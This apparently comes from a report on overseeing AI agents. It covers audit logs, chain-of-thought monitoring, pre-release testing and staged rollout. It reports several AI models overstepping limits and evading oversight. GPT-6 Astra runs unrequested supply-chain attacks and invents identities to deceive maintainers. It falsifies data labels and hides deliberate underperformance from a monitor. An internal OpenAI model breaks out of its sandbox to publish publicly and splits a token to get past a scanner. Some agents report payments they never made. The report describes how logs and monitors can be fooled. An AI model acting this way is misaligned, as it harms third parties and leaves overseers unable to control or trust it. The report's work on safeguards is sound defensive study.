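Here is an invented log record for the purchasing agent. A junior buyer, Reyes, has asked it to pay a supplier, and it has passed the task to a helper agent.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | `payments-helper-07` |
| Parent agent | `purchasing-agent` |
| User acted for | `d.reyes`, junior buyer |
| Model version | `vendor-model-4.2`, build of 14 September 2026 |
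| Tool | `pay_invoice`, version 3 |
| Arguments | Supplier S-2291, invoice 8830, $1,900, account ending 4471 |
| Authorisation decision | Allowed under policy PAY-6: agent may pay up to $2,000 a day without approval |
| Result | Bank accepted the payment, reference 77-1043 |
| Time | 6 October 2026, 14:03:22 UTC |
| Correlation identifier | `req-5512` |

The parent field lets an investigator trace the helper's payment back to the agent that assigned it. The model version matters because the developer may have replaced the model before anyone investigates. The arguments give the recipient account and the amount, and the result shows whether the bank carried out the request or refused it.

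Suppose the agent makes 75 payments in a week. Reyes, who has no right to pay anyone, requested five of them, each for $1,900, to a friend's company that did no work. If the log names only the agent, all 75 entries look equally legitimate, since the purchasing agent is allowed to make payments. If the log also names the user, the finance department can search for payments requested by people without payment rights and find the five. The authorisation field then shows that they went through because the policy service checked the agent's rights but not the user's.

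It is just as unhelpful for an agent to use Reyes's own account, because the log then names only Reyes and nobody can tell the agent's payments from those Reyes made by hand. In OAuth, the widely used standard for delegating access, the agent presents a service with a credential called an access token, which can identify the agent in one field and the user in another. Kasselman and colleagues require services to use the user's identity when they decide on access, and audit records to include it.

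The user field identifies the person whose authority the agent used, who may not be the person who caused the action. If an outsider's email triggers the payment, the field will show the employee who asked the agent to process the mail. The investigator needs the text the model read to avoid wrongly blaming that employee.

Kasselman and colleagues' minimum record covers seven items, including the state of risk at the time of the decision and any later withdrawal of access. It omits the parent agent, the model version, the arguments and the result. The most serious gap is the missing arguments, which Zhao also points out. If the record shows only that the agent "requested a payment and the system allowed it", no one can tell from it whether a manager who approved $190 to one supplier also approved $1,900 to another.

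### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

Most agents keep a simple log file that malicious skills or tools can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. An attacker who takes over such an agent can make it pay an invoice and then delete the record of the payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has identified audit-trail integrity as a gap and wants logs that agents can't tamper with. The basic remedy is to let the agent's software add log entries but never change them, and preferably to keep the log on another machine under an account the agent can't use.

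A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. For each log entry $e_i$, the system calculates

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $\|$ means joining the two together. Each fingerprint therefore depends on all the entries before it. If someone alters entry 40 of 100, the stored fingerprints from the fortieth onwards no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log can simply recalculate those 61 fingerprints, which takes a fraction of a second. The deployer should therefore send the latest fingerprint to an outside party at regular intervals, so that a rewritten chain will not match the outsider's copy.

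Signing and hash-chaining a log does not reveal actions that were never logged. Zhao gives a hypothetical example in which a company claims that a person approved every external email with an attachment that its agent sent in March. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and every signature is valid. The log contains three such emails, but the company's mail gateway, which all external email must pass through, recorded four.

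Zhao gives a short proof of this. It compares a history in which the agent sent three approved emails with one in which it also sent an unapproved fourth and left it out of its log. The log is identical in both, so an auditor who reads only that log must reach the same verdict in both, and confirming the claim would be wrong in the second. The auditor can therefore confirm the claim only with an independently written record that would have captured any violation. To refute it, the auditor needs only one email and a complete approval log with no approval for it. In the invented case, the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth email, because people could also use its mail account and the gateway didn't record who had used it.

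The proof assumes that the independent writer is accurate and outside the control of whoever runs the agent. The second condition is hard to meet in a small company where one administrator manages both the agent and the mail server.

*Hearsay* (2026) ran five harnesses on fourteen tasks and gave the resulting records to AI models from three vendors and to a panel of people. These readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten, but when the records were deliberately altered, even the best reader noticed only half of the alterations. Zhao reports that in the same study a hash chain over the harness's own log detected none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. The outside log recorded what passed between harness and model, so it would presumably miss any action that never went through that channel.

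The study also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the record, so most deployers will have to arrange a second record themselves. For the purchasing agent, the bank's list of payments already serves as one, and the company can compare it with the log. A payment with no log entry points to an omission or a bypass, and a log entry with no matching payment may mean that the agent reported a payment it never made.

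Agents can report actions they haven't taken, as Shapira and colleagues found with their OpenClaw agents, so an agent's message that it has paid an invoice should be checked against the bank's record. Approvals need the same kind of check. If the only record that Reyes clicked "yes" is in the agent's chat window, the evidence comes from the software under suspicion. Kasselman and colleagues therefore count a click in the agent's interface as authorisation only if it is tied to a grant from a separate authorisation server. Even a genuine grant doesn't show whether the approver understood what it covered.

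### The chain of thought as evidence

The chain of thought may help an investigator tell whether an agent was deceived, mistaken or acting against its instructions. For example, if an agent's reasoning before it made a false payment includes "the email says the finance director has already approved this", the investigator can examine that email next. The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers log reasoning for this purpose, including the plans an agent considered and rejected.

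In 2025 Korbak and colleagues, including several OpenAI researchers, argued that developers should deliberately preserve models' written reasoning as evidence. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) explains that models write out their reasoning mainly because it improves their performance, and that another model can then inspect it for signs of trouble. This monitoring is possible because of how models currently work, though nobody designed them for it. Gizmodo notes that Korbak's paper described the mechanism as valuable but "fragile".

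*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways that training can destroy the monitorability of a model's reasoning. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor objects to its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that the monitor accepts. A developer can also cause this by accident if the reasoning leaks into the material that is graded during training. A third danger is latent reasoning, in which the model does intermediate work in internal numbers and writes down little or none of it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks monitoring into a chain of five conditions. One is that the model needs to write out its reasoning to solve complex problems. If it doesn't need to, it could produce an ordinary-looking explanation that has little to do with its decision.

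Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and there is some evidence that parts of it don't. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured how much each step influenced the final answer. On school-level maths problems, the text after step five of six had a negligible or negative effect. On two kinds of logic and symbol puzzle, the cut-off came between about 70 per cent of the way through and the end. These were short exercises without tools, so the figures can't be applied to an agent that works for hours. But they suggest that the last few sentences before an action, which an investigator would naturally read first, may explain it less well than earlier ones.

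The usefulness of a chain of thought also depends on the type of decision. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites a benchmark, MonitorBench, on which monitors had more difficulty when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the intermediate steps. The purchasing agent's chain of thought would therefore be more useful for detecting an elaborate scheme to split payments than for explaining why the agent copied one wrong account number.

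In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the company also found Astra less likely overall to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still concluded that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment besides reading its chain of thought.

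Around the same time, several AI safety experts were alarmed by reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the model repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until humans could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

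How much a clean chain of thought should reassure an investigator depends on how often out-of-scope actions show up in the reasoning. Suppose that one task in a thousand involves such an action, that 60 per cent of these actions are apparent from the reasoning, and that the reasoning never looks suspicious otherwise. After reading clean reasoning, the investigator should lower the chance of an out-of-scope action from 0.1 per cent to about 0.04 per cent. If only 20 per cent are apparent, the chance falls only to about 0.08 per cent, and the investigator has learned very little. In both cases, suspicious reasoning is still a good reason to investigate. A deployer should therefore keep the chain of thought where the developer makes it available and use it to find leads, while relying on records from the bank and the authorisation server to establish what happened.

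### Retention and privacy

A log detailed enough for an investigator is also attractive to a thief. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log may contain the task, the agent's reasoning, personal data it retrieved and details from its credentials. Services can leave some of this out. Kasselman and colleagues advise them to log an identifier or hash of an access token instead of the token itself, which a thief might be able to use. Other sensitive material, such as the supplier's email or, for a medical agent, the patient's symptoms, is the evidence the log is meant to preserve.

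Logging can also threaten the privacy of employees and customers. Chan and colleagues point out that, as agents take over more of a person's activities, records about the agents become records about the person, and governments or deployers could misuse them for surveillance. Data protection law may treat the logs as personal data. Business customers often want no logs at all, and some cloud providers offered such terms in 2024, although Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. Logs kept for 72 hours would be of little use to a company that discovers a false invoice when it closes its monthly books. Some harms take far longer to emerge, and Chan and colleagues conclude that logs may have to be kept after the agents they describe are gone.

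Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox and doubt that engineering alone can resolve it. Their suggestions include layered audit trails, disclosure of only the relevant parts, and retention rules that separate routine data from evidence a regulator may need. For the purchasing agent, the company might keep the ten fields of each payment record for as long as it keeps its accounts, and delete the emails, prompts and reasoning after 90 days unless someone has opened an investigation.

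A company could keep a hash of each deleted email, so that a supplier who later produced the original could prove it was the same email. But hashes protect short values poorly, because a computer can hash every possibility, such as all 100 million eight-digit account numbers, and look for a match. The company would therefore need to mix in a secret key.

Access to records can be limited as well as retention. Chan and colleagues distinguish how detailed the records are from how many of them a person may see. An auditor who checks monthly totals doesn't need names, while someone investigating Reyes's five payments needs the full records of those five tasks but has no right to see the other 70. Zhao likewise wants the independent second record to hold only the fields needed to check the claim.

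Even with these measures, deleting the text after 90 days would remove information that might explain why the agent went ahead with a payment. The company could still establish who requested the payment and whether its policy allowed it.

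## Testing a model through early access before release

Giving outside evaluators early access to a model lets its developer find some problems before release, whereas logs help only once an agent has started work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had begun this kind of testing by February 2024, according to its publications index. Late that year, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

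A purchasing agent might be able to forge an invoice but never do it. Researchers therefore distinguish capability, what a model can do when pushed, from propensity, what it tends to do without that pressure. To measure capability, evaluators switch off the model's safeguards and push it to perform as well as it can. To measure propensity, they need a situation that looks like ordinary work and a prompt that doesn't hint at the bad behaviour. Evaluators may also attack the safeguards to see how much effort it takes to get past them.

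### How a test round runs

A round of early-access testing starts with an agreement between the developer and the evaluator. The two sides must settle which model the evaluators get, how long they have it, how much of its workings they may see, and what they may publish. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as voluntary.

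The model that testers receive is usually a checkpoint, a version saved during training. If the developer keeps training it, the results may not hold for the model that customers receive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the checkpoint given to Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, as near-final and representative. Apollo tested it for three days.

The evaluators run the model in a harness on prepared tasks. Much of their work is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance through better prompts and tools and more computing power. AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing for agents changes both their measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. In one AISI test published in December 2026, the median successful run by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*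 (2026). A 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of those successes into failures.

Someone then has to read the transcripts, because a score can mislead. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations by taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A pass achieved by cheating overstates the skill under test, but it is useful evidence of the model's propensity to cheat.

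The developer usually publishes some of the results in a system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for Astra, released with the model on 3 September 2026, summarised AISI's early findings. AISI published a fuller report on 28 September.

A voluntary agreement does not let the evaluator block a release. A developer that receives a bad result can retrain the model, add safeguards, delay the release, or release the model anyway and disclose the problem. OpenAI released Astra with extra safeguards and disclosed that the model had carried out simulated attacks nobody had asked for. It justified the release on the grounds that Astra had done better overall than Sol in its alignment tests.

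### How deep the access goes

Developers can allow several kinds of access, separately or together.

| Access | What the evaluator can learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How well the product resists misuse and attack as customers will get it | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous skill |
| Safeguards off | What the model can or will do if the outer protections fail | How often the protections would have stopped it |
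| Reasoning visible | Whether the model noticed a rule before breaking it, or mentioned being tested | Reasoning that the model never wrote down |
| Further training allowed | What the model can do once someone has trained away its refusals | What it would do unaltered |
| Internal documents and staff | Whether the test resembles the training material, and how the harness and monitors work | Anything the developer doesn't know or doesn't share |

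Output-only access works well for testing prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks on a version of Astra with its safeguards on. If an attacker had fifteen attempts, the estimated chance that at least one would work was 8.5 per cent on average, compared with 27.0 per cent for Sol. An attacker who can email a purchasing agent can easily send fifteen emails, so this figure is more useful to a deployer than the success rate of a single attempt.

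The same access is poorly suited to measuring dangerous knowledge. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, which asks about the practical know-how behind biological threats, Astra scored 63 per cent, below the expert baseline of 80 per cent. It had refused many questions, and its score rose to 90 per cent when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. The true figure presumably lies between the two. An evaluator allowed to train the model to stop refusing could measure its knowledge more directly, and could also estimate what a thief might get from a stolen copy. Further training can undo other protections too. AISI found in October 2026 that removing hazardous material from the training data of openly released protein models was an effective safeguard, but that it may not survive later fine-tuning.

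Visible reasoning matters most for questions about propensity, but developers don't always provide it. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought on two of its three days of testing. It couldn't read Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5. AISI noted that even the reasoning summaries offered to ordinary users were often missing, up to 80 per cent of them on long simulated cyber tasks.

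CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, shows how knowing a system's design can help testers. CAISI used early access in 2025 to learn how the system was built, and attacked the product after its release. It found two flaws that, under certain conditions, could let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. CAISI first thought other protections made the flaws useless, but it then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. According to OpenAI, the combined attack worked about half the time. A tester who examined only the software or only the model could easily have missed it.

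### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

AISI tested the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from general release. The model had to take over a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", a 32-step task that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the task. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

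A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes AISI as saying that this checkpoint also solved a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved Cooling Tower before.

Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show reliably whether the model improved. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 26 to 88 per cent for 6 in 10. If both checkpoints were equally able, a gap this large would still appear by chance about 37 per cent of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely than the doubling from three to six alone would suggest. One success is still enough to prove that a model can do a task, which is often the main question in a capability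 test.

The result also provides little evidence about how the model would perform against a well-defended company. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring.

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models had succeeded by the start of December. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95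 per cent confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's underlying success rate is above about 78 per cent.

However, an error in the network's configuration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, so they didn't have to break in from outside. The network still had no security team watching it, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside the network and starting from inside it separately.

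A model can score perfectly on one test and only modestly on another. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from a benchmark of real software and hardware, where solving a challenge may require finding a previously unknown flaw. Astra found and exploited several such flaws that Sol had not identified, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved. Neither model solved any in the top category.

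### GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks

AISI's main test of Astra was about propensity. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model stuck on a hard security exercise would attack someone outside the exercise. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the real target relies on, and so harms people who have nothing to do with the exercise. Several models had behaved this way in earlier tests that reached real systems.

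The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios. Most began by giving the agent a summary of many hours of failed work, like those a harness produces when a task becomes too long for the model's memory. The instructions listed the networks the agent was allowed to attack. The public internet wasn't on the list, but access to it appeared to be enabled. Another model, mainly Claude Opus 5, simulated the result of every tool call, so the agent couldn't reach any real systems. Each scenario ran five times, for up to 200 turns. AISI had turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, which are separate programs meant to block such activity, and could read the model's full chain of thought.

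Astra reached the last stage of the attack, an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outside project, in 29.2 per cent of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, in none. During the attacks, Astra invented identities to deceive the software's maintainers. Souly and colleagues regard the figures as lower bounds because some runs used up their budget before reaching the last stage.

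How precise is 29.2 per cent? The researchers set aside the ten scenarios that had most often provoked the behaviour in early testing, and used the other 90 to measure it more broadly. Five runs of each make about 450. If every run were independent, the 95 per cent margin would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.292 \times 0.708}{450}} \approx 0.042,$$

which gives a range of about 25 to 33 per cent. But five runs of one scenario are likely to resemble each other. In the worst case they carry no more information than a single run, which leaves 90 observations and a range of about 20 to 39 per cent. The same pessimistic calculation for Sol gives roughly 1 to 11 per cent. The two ranges don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the models.

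The design of the test seems to matter more than the number of runs. In an earlier version, summarised in OpenAI's system card, AISI counted this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. AISI then made the simulation more realistic, among other changes, and the rate more than doubled. The two versions may not have counted exactly the same thing, but a deployer who saw only the first figure and its narrow statistical margin would have badly underestimated the second.

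The wording of the instructions had an even larger effect. On the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra completed the attack in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. Deployers should include such a line but shouldn't depend on it, since 8 per cent is a high rate for an action this serious.

In those ten scenarios, Astra also asked permission for a specific action in 82 per cent of runs, and always got the same automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated that reply as approval in 44 per cent of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. A purchasing agent whose harness answers every question with "continue" could make the same mistake, which is another reason to accept approvals only from a separate authorisation server.

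In OpenAI's own tests, the two models ranked in the opposite order. One test placed a tempting but forbidden target next to very hard security problems. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target 55.4 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It says it did not specifically train Astra on planted targets, although Astra's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions generally.

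Both results can be right. Astra may have learned to leave nearby infrastructure alone without learning the broader rule about strangers' software. If so, the claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol depends on which temptations the tests include, and outside testers are valuable largely because they think of different ones. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish reliability elsewhere.

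One objection to AISI's result is that Astra may have attacked because it had worked out that nobody real was involved. Souly and colleagues accept that this may have driven some of the behaviour and may partly explain the increase from Sol to Astra. They still find the behaviour worrying because Astra sometimes attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence that targets were fake was wrong. In one run it called a string artificial because it was 63 characters long, when it was 64. They also argue that Astra broke its instructions, whatever it believed. That last argument is sound, but deployers still wouldn't know how often the model would do this to a real company.

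### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose that evaluators run an agent 300 times and see no out-of-scope action. If the true rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

A rate near 1 per cent is therefore still compatible with the test. At that rate, an agent would take about 10,000 out-of-scope actions over a million tasks, which a deployer running 10,000 tasks a day would complete in 100 days. The upper bound on the rate is roughly $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of clean runs, so evaluators would need about three million clean runs to rule out a rate above one in a million.

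Apollo's work on Astra shows why the number of test runs matters. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent. A test of 300 runs would have missed this about 60 per cent of the time. When the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, Apollo saw no falsification in 20,000 runs, which lowers the upper bound on its rate to about 150 in a million.

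This many runs are affordable only for short tasks. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy cost a median of $429 each, so 300 of them would cost about $130,000 and three million about $1.3 billion.

Evaluators can get round some of this by testing the situations most likely to cause trouble, as AISI did. This measures how often the model misbehaves in those situations, but someone else has to estimate how often they arise. To use invented frequencies, if one task in 10,000 left an agent as stuck and as likely to attack as AISI's scenarios did, a rate of 29.2 per cent would mean about 29 attacks in a million tasks. If only one task in ten million did, there would probably be no attacks in a million tasks. The deployer is best placed to find the real frequency from its logs, but an evaluator working before release has no logs.

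Targeted testing also finds only the failures testers think to look for. AISI based its scenarios on incidents that had already happened, and Help Net Security quotes AISI's view that spotting new kinds of failure "remains an urgent and open technical question". The $3/n$ bound is limited in the same way, because it holds only for tasks like the ones in the test, and a million real tasks will include some that no tester imagined.

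### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. In one OpenAI training run in 2025, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. In Apollo's tests, Astra wrote that it was being evaluated in 50.6 per cent of samples at its highest level of reasoning effort and 41.1 per cent at its second-highest, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at that second level. The OpenAI and Apollo figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend, but the comparison between Astra and GPT-5.5 used the same tests.

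Apollo thought the low rates of misbehaviour it had found, including the 17 cases in 10,000, were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, given so much awareness and so little time.

Suppose a model recognises half of 300 test runs as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 150 runs are evidence of how it behaves in use, so the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour after a clean result doubles to 2 per cent. If it recognises every run, the test provides no evidence of good behaviour in use, however many runs there are. Awareness can also make behaviour worse. A model that thinks no real people are involved may become more reckless, as may have happened in AISI's simulations. An evaluator can't correct the result upwards or downwards without knowing which effect is present.

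More realistic tests help to some extent. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and Sol each produce the next turn. A monitoring program flagged 34 serious out-of-scope or deceptive actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6 per cent of these runs, far less often than in Apollo's runs but more often than in Sol's (2.8 per cent) or the original conversations (0.76 per cent). When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

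This is a decent reply, but it has two gaps. Only the developer holds that many real conversations, so an outside evaluator can't repeat the exercise without deep access. The method also detects a model's awareness of being tested only when the model puts it into words. OpenAI instructed both models, Sol and Astra, to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it would underperform and hide it unprompted. But it does mean that when Astra's reasoning doesn't mention a test, that is weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed one.

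Hiding the test completely is difficult. In April 2026 AISI described putting an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

### Short access and dependence on the developer

Three days is very little time to test an agent whose successful runs can take 42.6 hours. Evaluators can run many copies at once, and Apollo had high-throughput access, but they can read the results of a long run, improve the set-up and try again at most once. AISI also said that limited time had reduced the depth of its work on whether people can monitor Astra. It tested the model on questions that involved no tools but could not complete the tests on agents, the ones a deployer would most want to see.

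Developers can fairly answer that an evaluator can build its tasks and harness months ahead and spend the access period running them, as long as the tasks are still hard enough when the model arrives. Zero Energy took five months to build, and models released in the same year beat it. Longer access also leaves a model untested in public for longer while competitors release theirs, a commercial cost that developers will be reluctant to bear. Even so, a period of days seems hard to defend for a model that OpenAI itself placed at its Critical level for cyber security.

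Evaluators' dependence on the developer is the more awkward problem. The developer chooses the checkpoint, the dates and the depth of access, and an evaluator who publishes an embarrassing report may worry about not being invited back. AISI's work on Astra is some evidence against the worst version of this fear, because its findings contradicted the developer's message on release day and both AISI and OpenAI published them. But we can't tell from published cases how many findings evaluators softened or never released.

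Outside evaluators could instead work inside the company. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Embedded evaluators could follow a model throughout training rather than first seeing it in the week before release. They could check whether a test resembles the training material, ask engineers how a safeguard works, and look at real conversations to make tests more realistic. They would still rely on the company for workspace and access. Their independence would depend largely on whether they can choose their own questions, publish without the company's approval, and report to someone with the power to delay a release.

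Deeper access is risky because a model is most harmful with its safeguards off, and evaluators have made mistakes with such models. In one AISI exercise, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack, and AISI had turned on internet access so that they could download tools. Nobody told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and OpenAI recounts that AISI identified this as a possible cause of what followed. Developers therefore have good reason to hesitate before handing over an unprotected model, and evaluators who want more access have to show that they can contain the models they receive. On 1 October 2026, AISI described changes to the security of its test environment and said that work remained.

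Early-access testing also doesn't cover what the deployer adds later, such as a supplier register, payment rules or helper agents. Jenkins and colleagues want analysis before deployment to include cascades, in which one agent's failure causes failures in others that depend on it. Only the deployer can do this analysis for its own system. A company that uses a newly released model in its purchasing agent should first run its own trials with dummy accounts and fake invoices, including a few tasks that the agent can't complete without breaking a rule.

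## Releasing in stages and repeating evaluations

A company that has tried its purchasing agent on dummy accounts and fake invoices doesn't yet know how the agent will handle real ones. In a staged release, a few people use the agent first, with few permissions, and the company adds users and permissions only if the results are good enough. The developer does this with the model, and the deployer then repeats it with the finished agent, whose tools and rules the developer has never seen. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, counts a system as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation". By that definition, monitoring has to start with the first small group of users.

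### From a few users to everyone

Here is a possible plan for the purchasing agent, with invented thresholds.

| Stage and users | Permissions | What the company measures | Moves on if | Goes back or stops if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel run, no users | Reads copies of real requests; the harness records proposed payments but sends none | Differences from what employees paid | 500 requests produce no payment to a wrong account | The agent tries to reach a forbidden system |
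| Pilot, five buyers | Drafts payments; a person approves each one | Rejected drafts, forbidden tool calls | Approvers reject under 1% of 1,000 drafts | The agent tries to get round a limit |
| Limited release, one department | Pays established suppliers up to $2,000 a day without approval | The same, plus a weekly comparison with the bank's records | Three months pass without an unexplained payment | A wrong payment goes out |
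| General release, all buyers | The same limits in every department | The same, plus repeated evaluations | The company wants to add a permission, which starts again at the parallel run | A wrong payment goes out, or a repeated test shows a clear decline |

A result between the last two columns delays the next stage. If approvers reject 2 per cent of drafts, for example, the company finds the cause, fixes it and repeats the pilot. An attempt to get round a limit sends the agent back even if the limit held, because the next limit might fail. The company should write these rules down before the first stage, since a team that has already announced a launch date will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

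A company can return to an earlier version of an agent only if it has kept the old model version, prompts and settings in working order. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency advises government bodies to have a rollback mechanism and continuous evaluation.

Small stages limit the damage but are slow to reveal rare failures. At 75 payments a week, an agent takes about 13 weeks to draft 1,000, and a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in that time. A deployer should expect the pilot to find common faults and the rare ones to turn up after general release.

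### OpenAI's long-horizon model

Developers often release a model to their own staff first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that the company trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In limited internal use, it also behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured.

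One incident involved the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to post to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its entry. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. OpenAI had limited who could use the model, but the model's work still reached the public, and rolling the model back could not undo that.

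In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the server that ran an evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them only when the program ran. It said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A control that checks one action at a time can easily miss this, since no single step contains the whole token.

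OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

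This is good evidence for starting small, but weaker evidence that the repairs worked. OpenAI published no counts, and it tested the safeguards on the kinds of failure it had designed them to catch. Its severity ratings are also debatable. In one of the "low-severity" misses, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop, and the command had no effect only because it timed out. A deployer would do better to grade such an action by what it would have done if it had succeeded.

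Internal use is not safe by default either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal tests and had no customers.

### Restricting a model or some of its functions

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only a limited release. AISI's tests of the model suggest that such a restriction should specify which version it covers. A month after the first round of tests, a newer checkpoint solved a simulated network that no model had solved before. An organisation that had assessed the earlier checkpoint would therefore have needed to assess the newer one before using it. Restricting the whole model also limits what the developer can learn, because fewer people use it and for fewer purposes.

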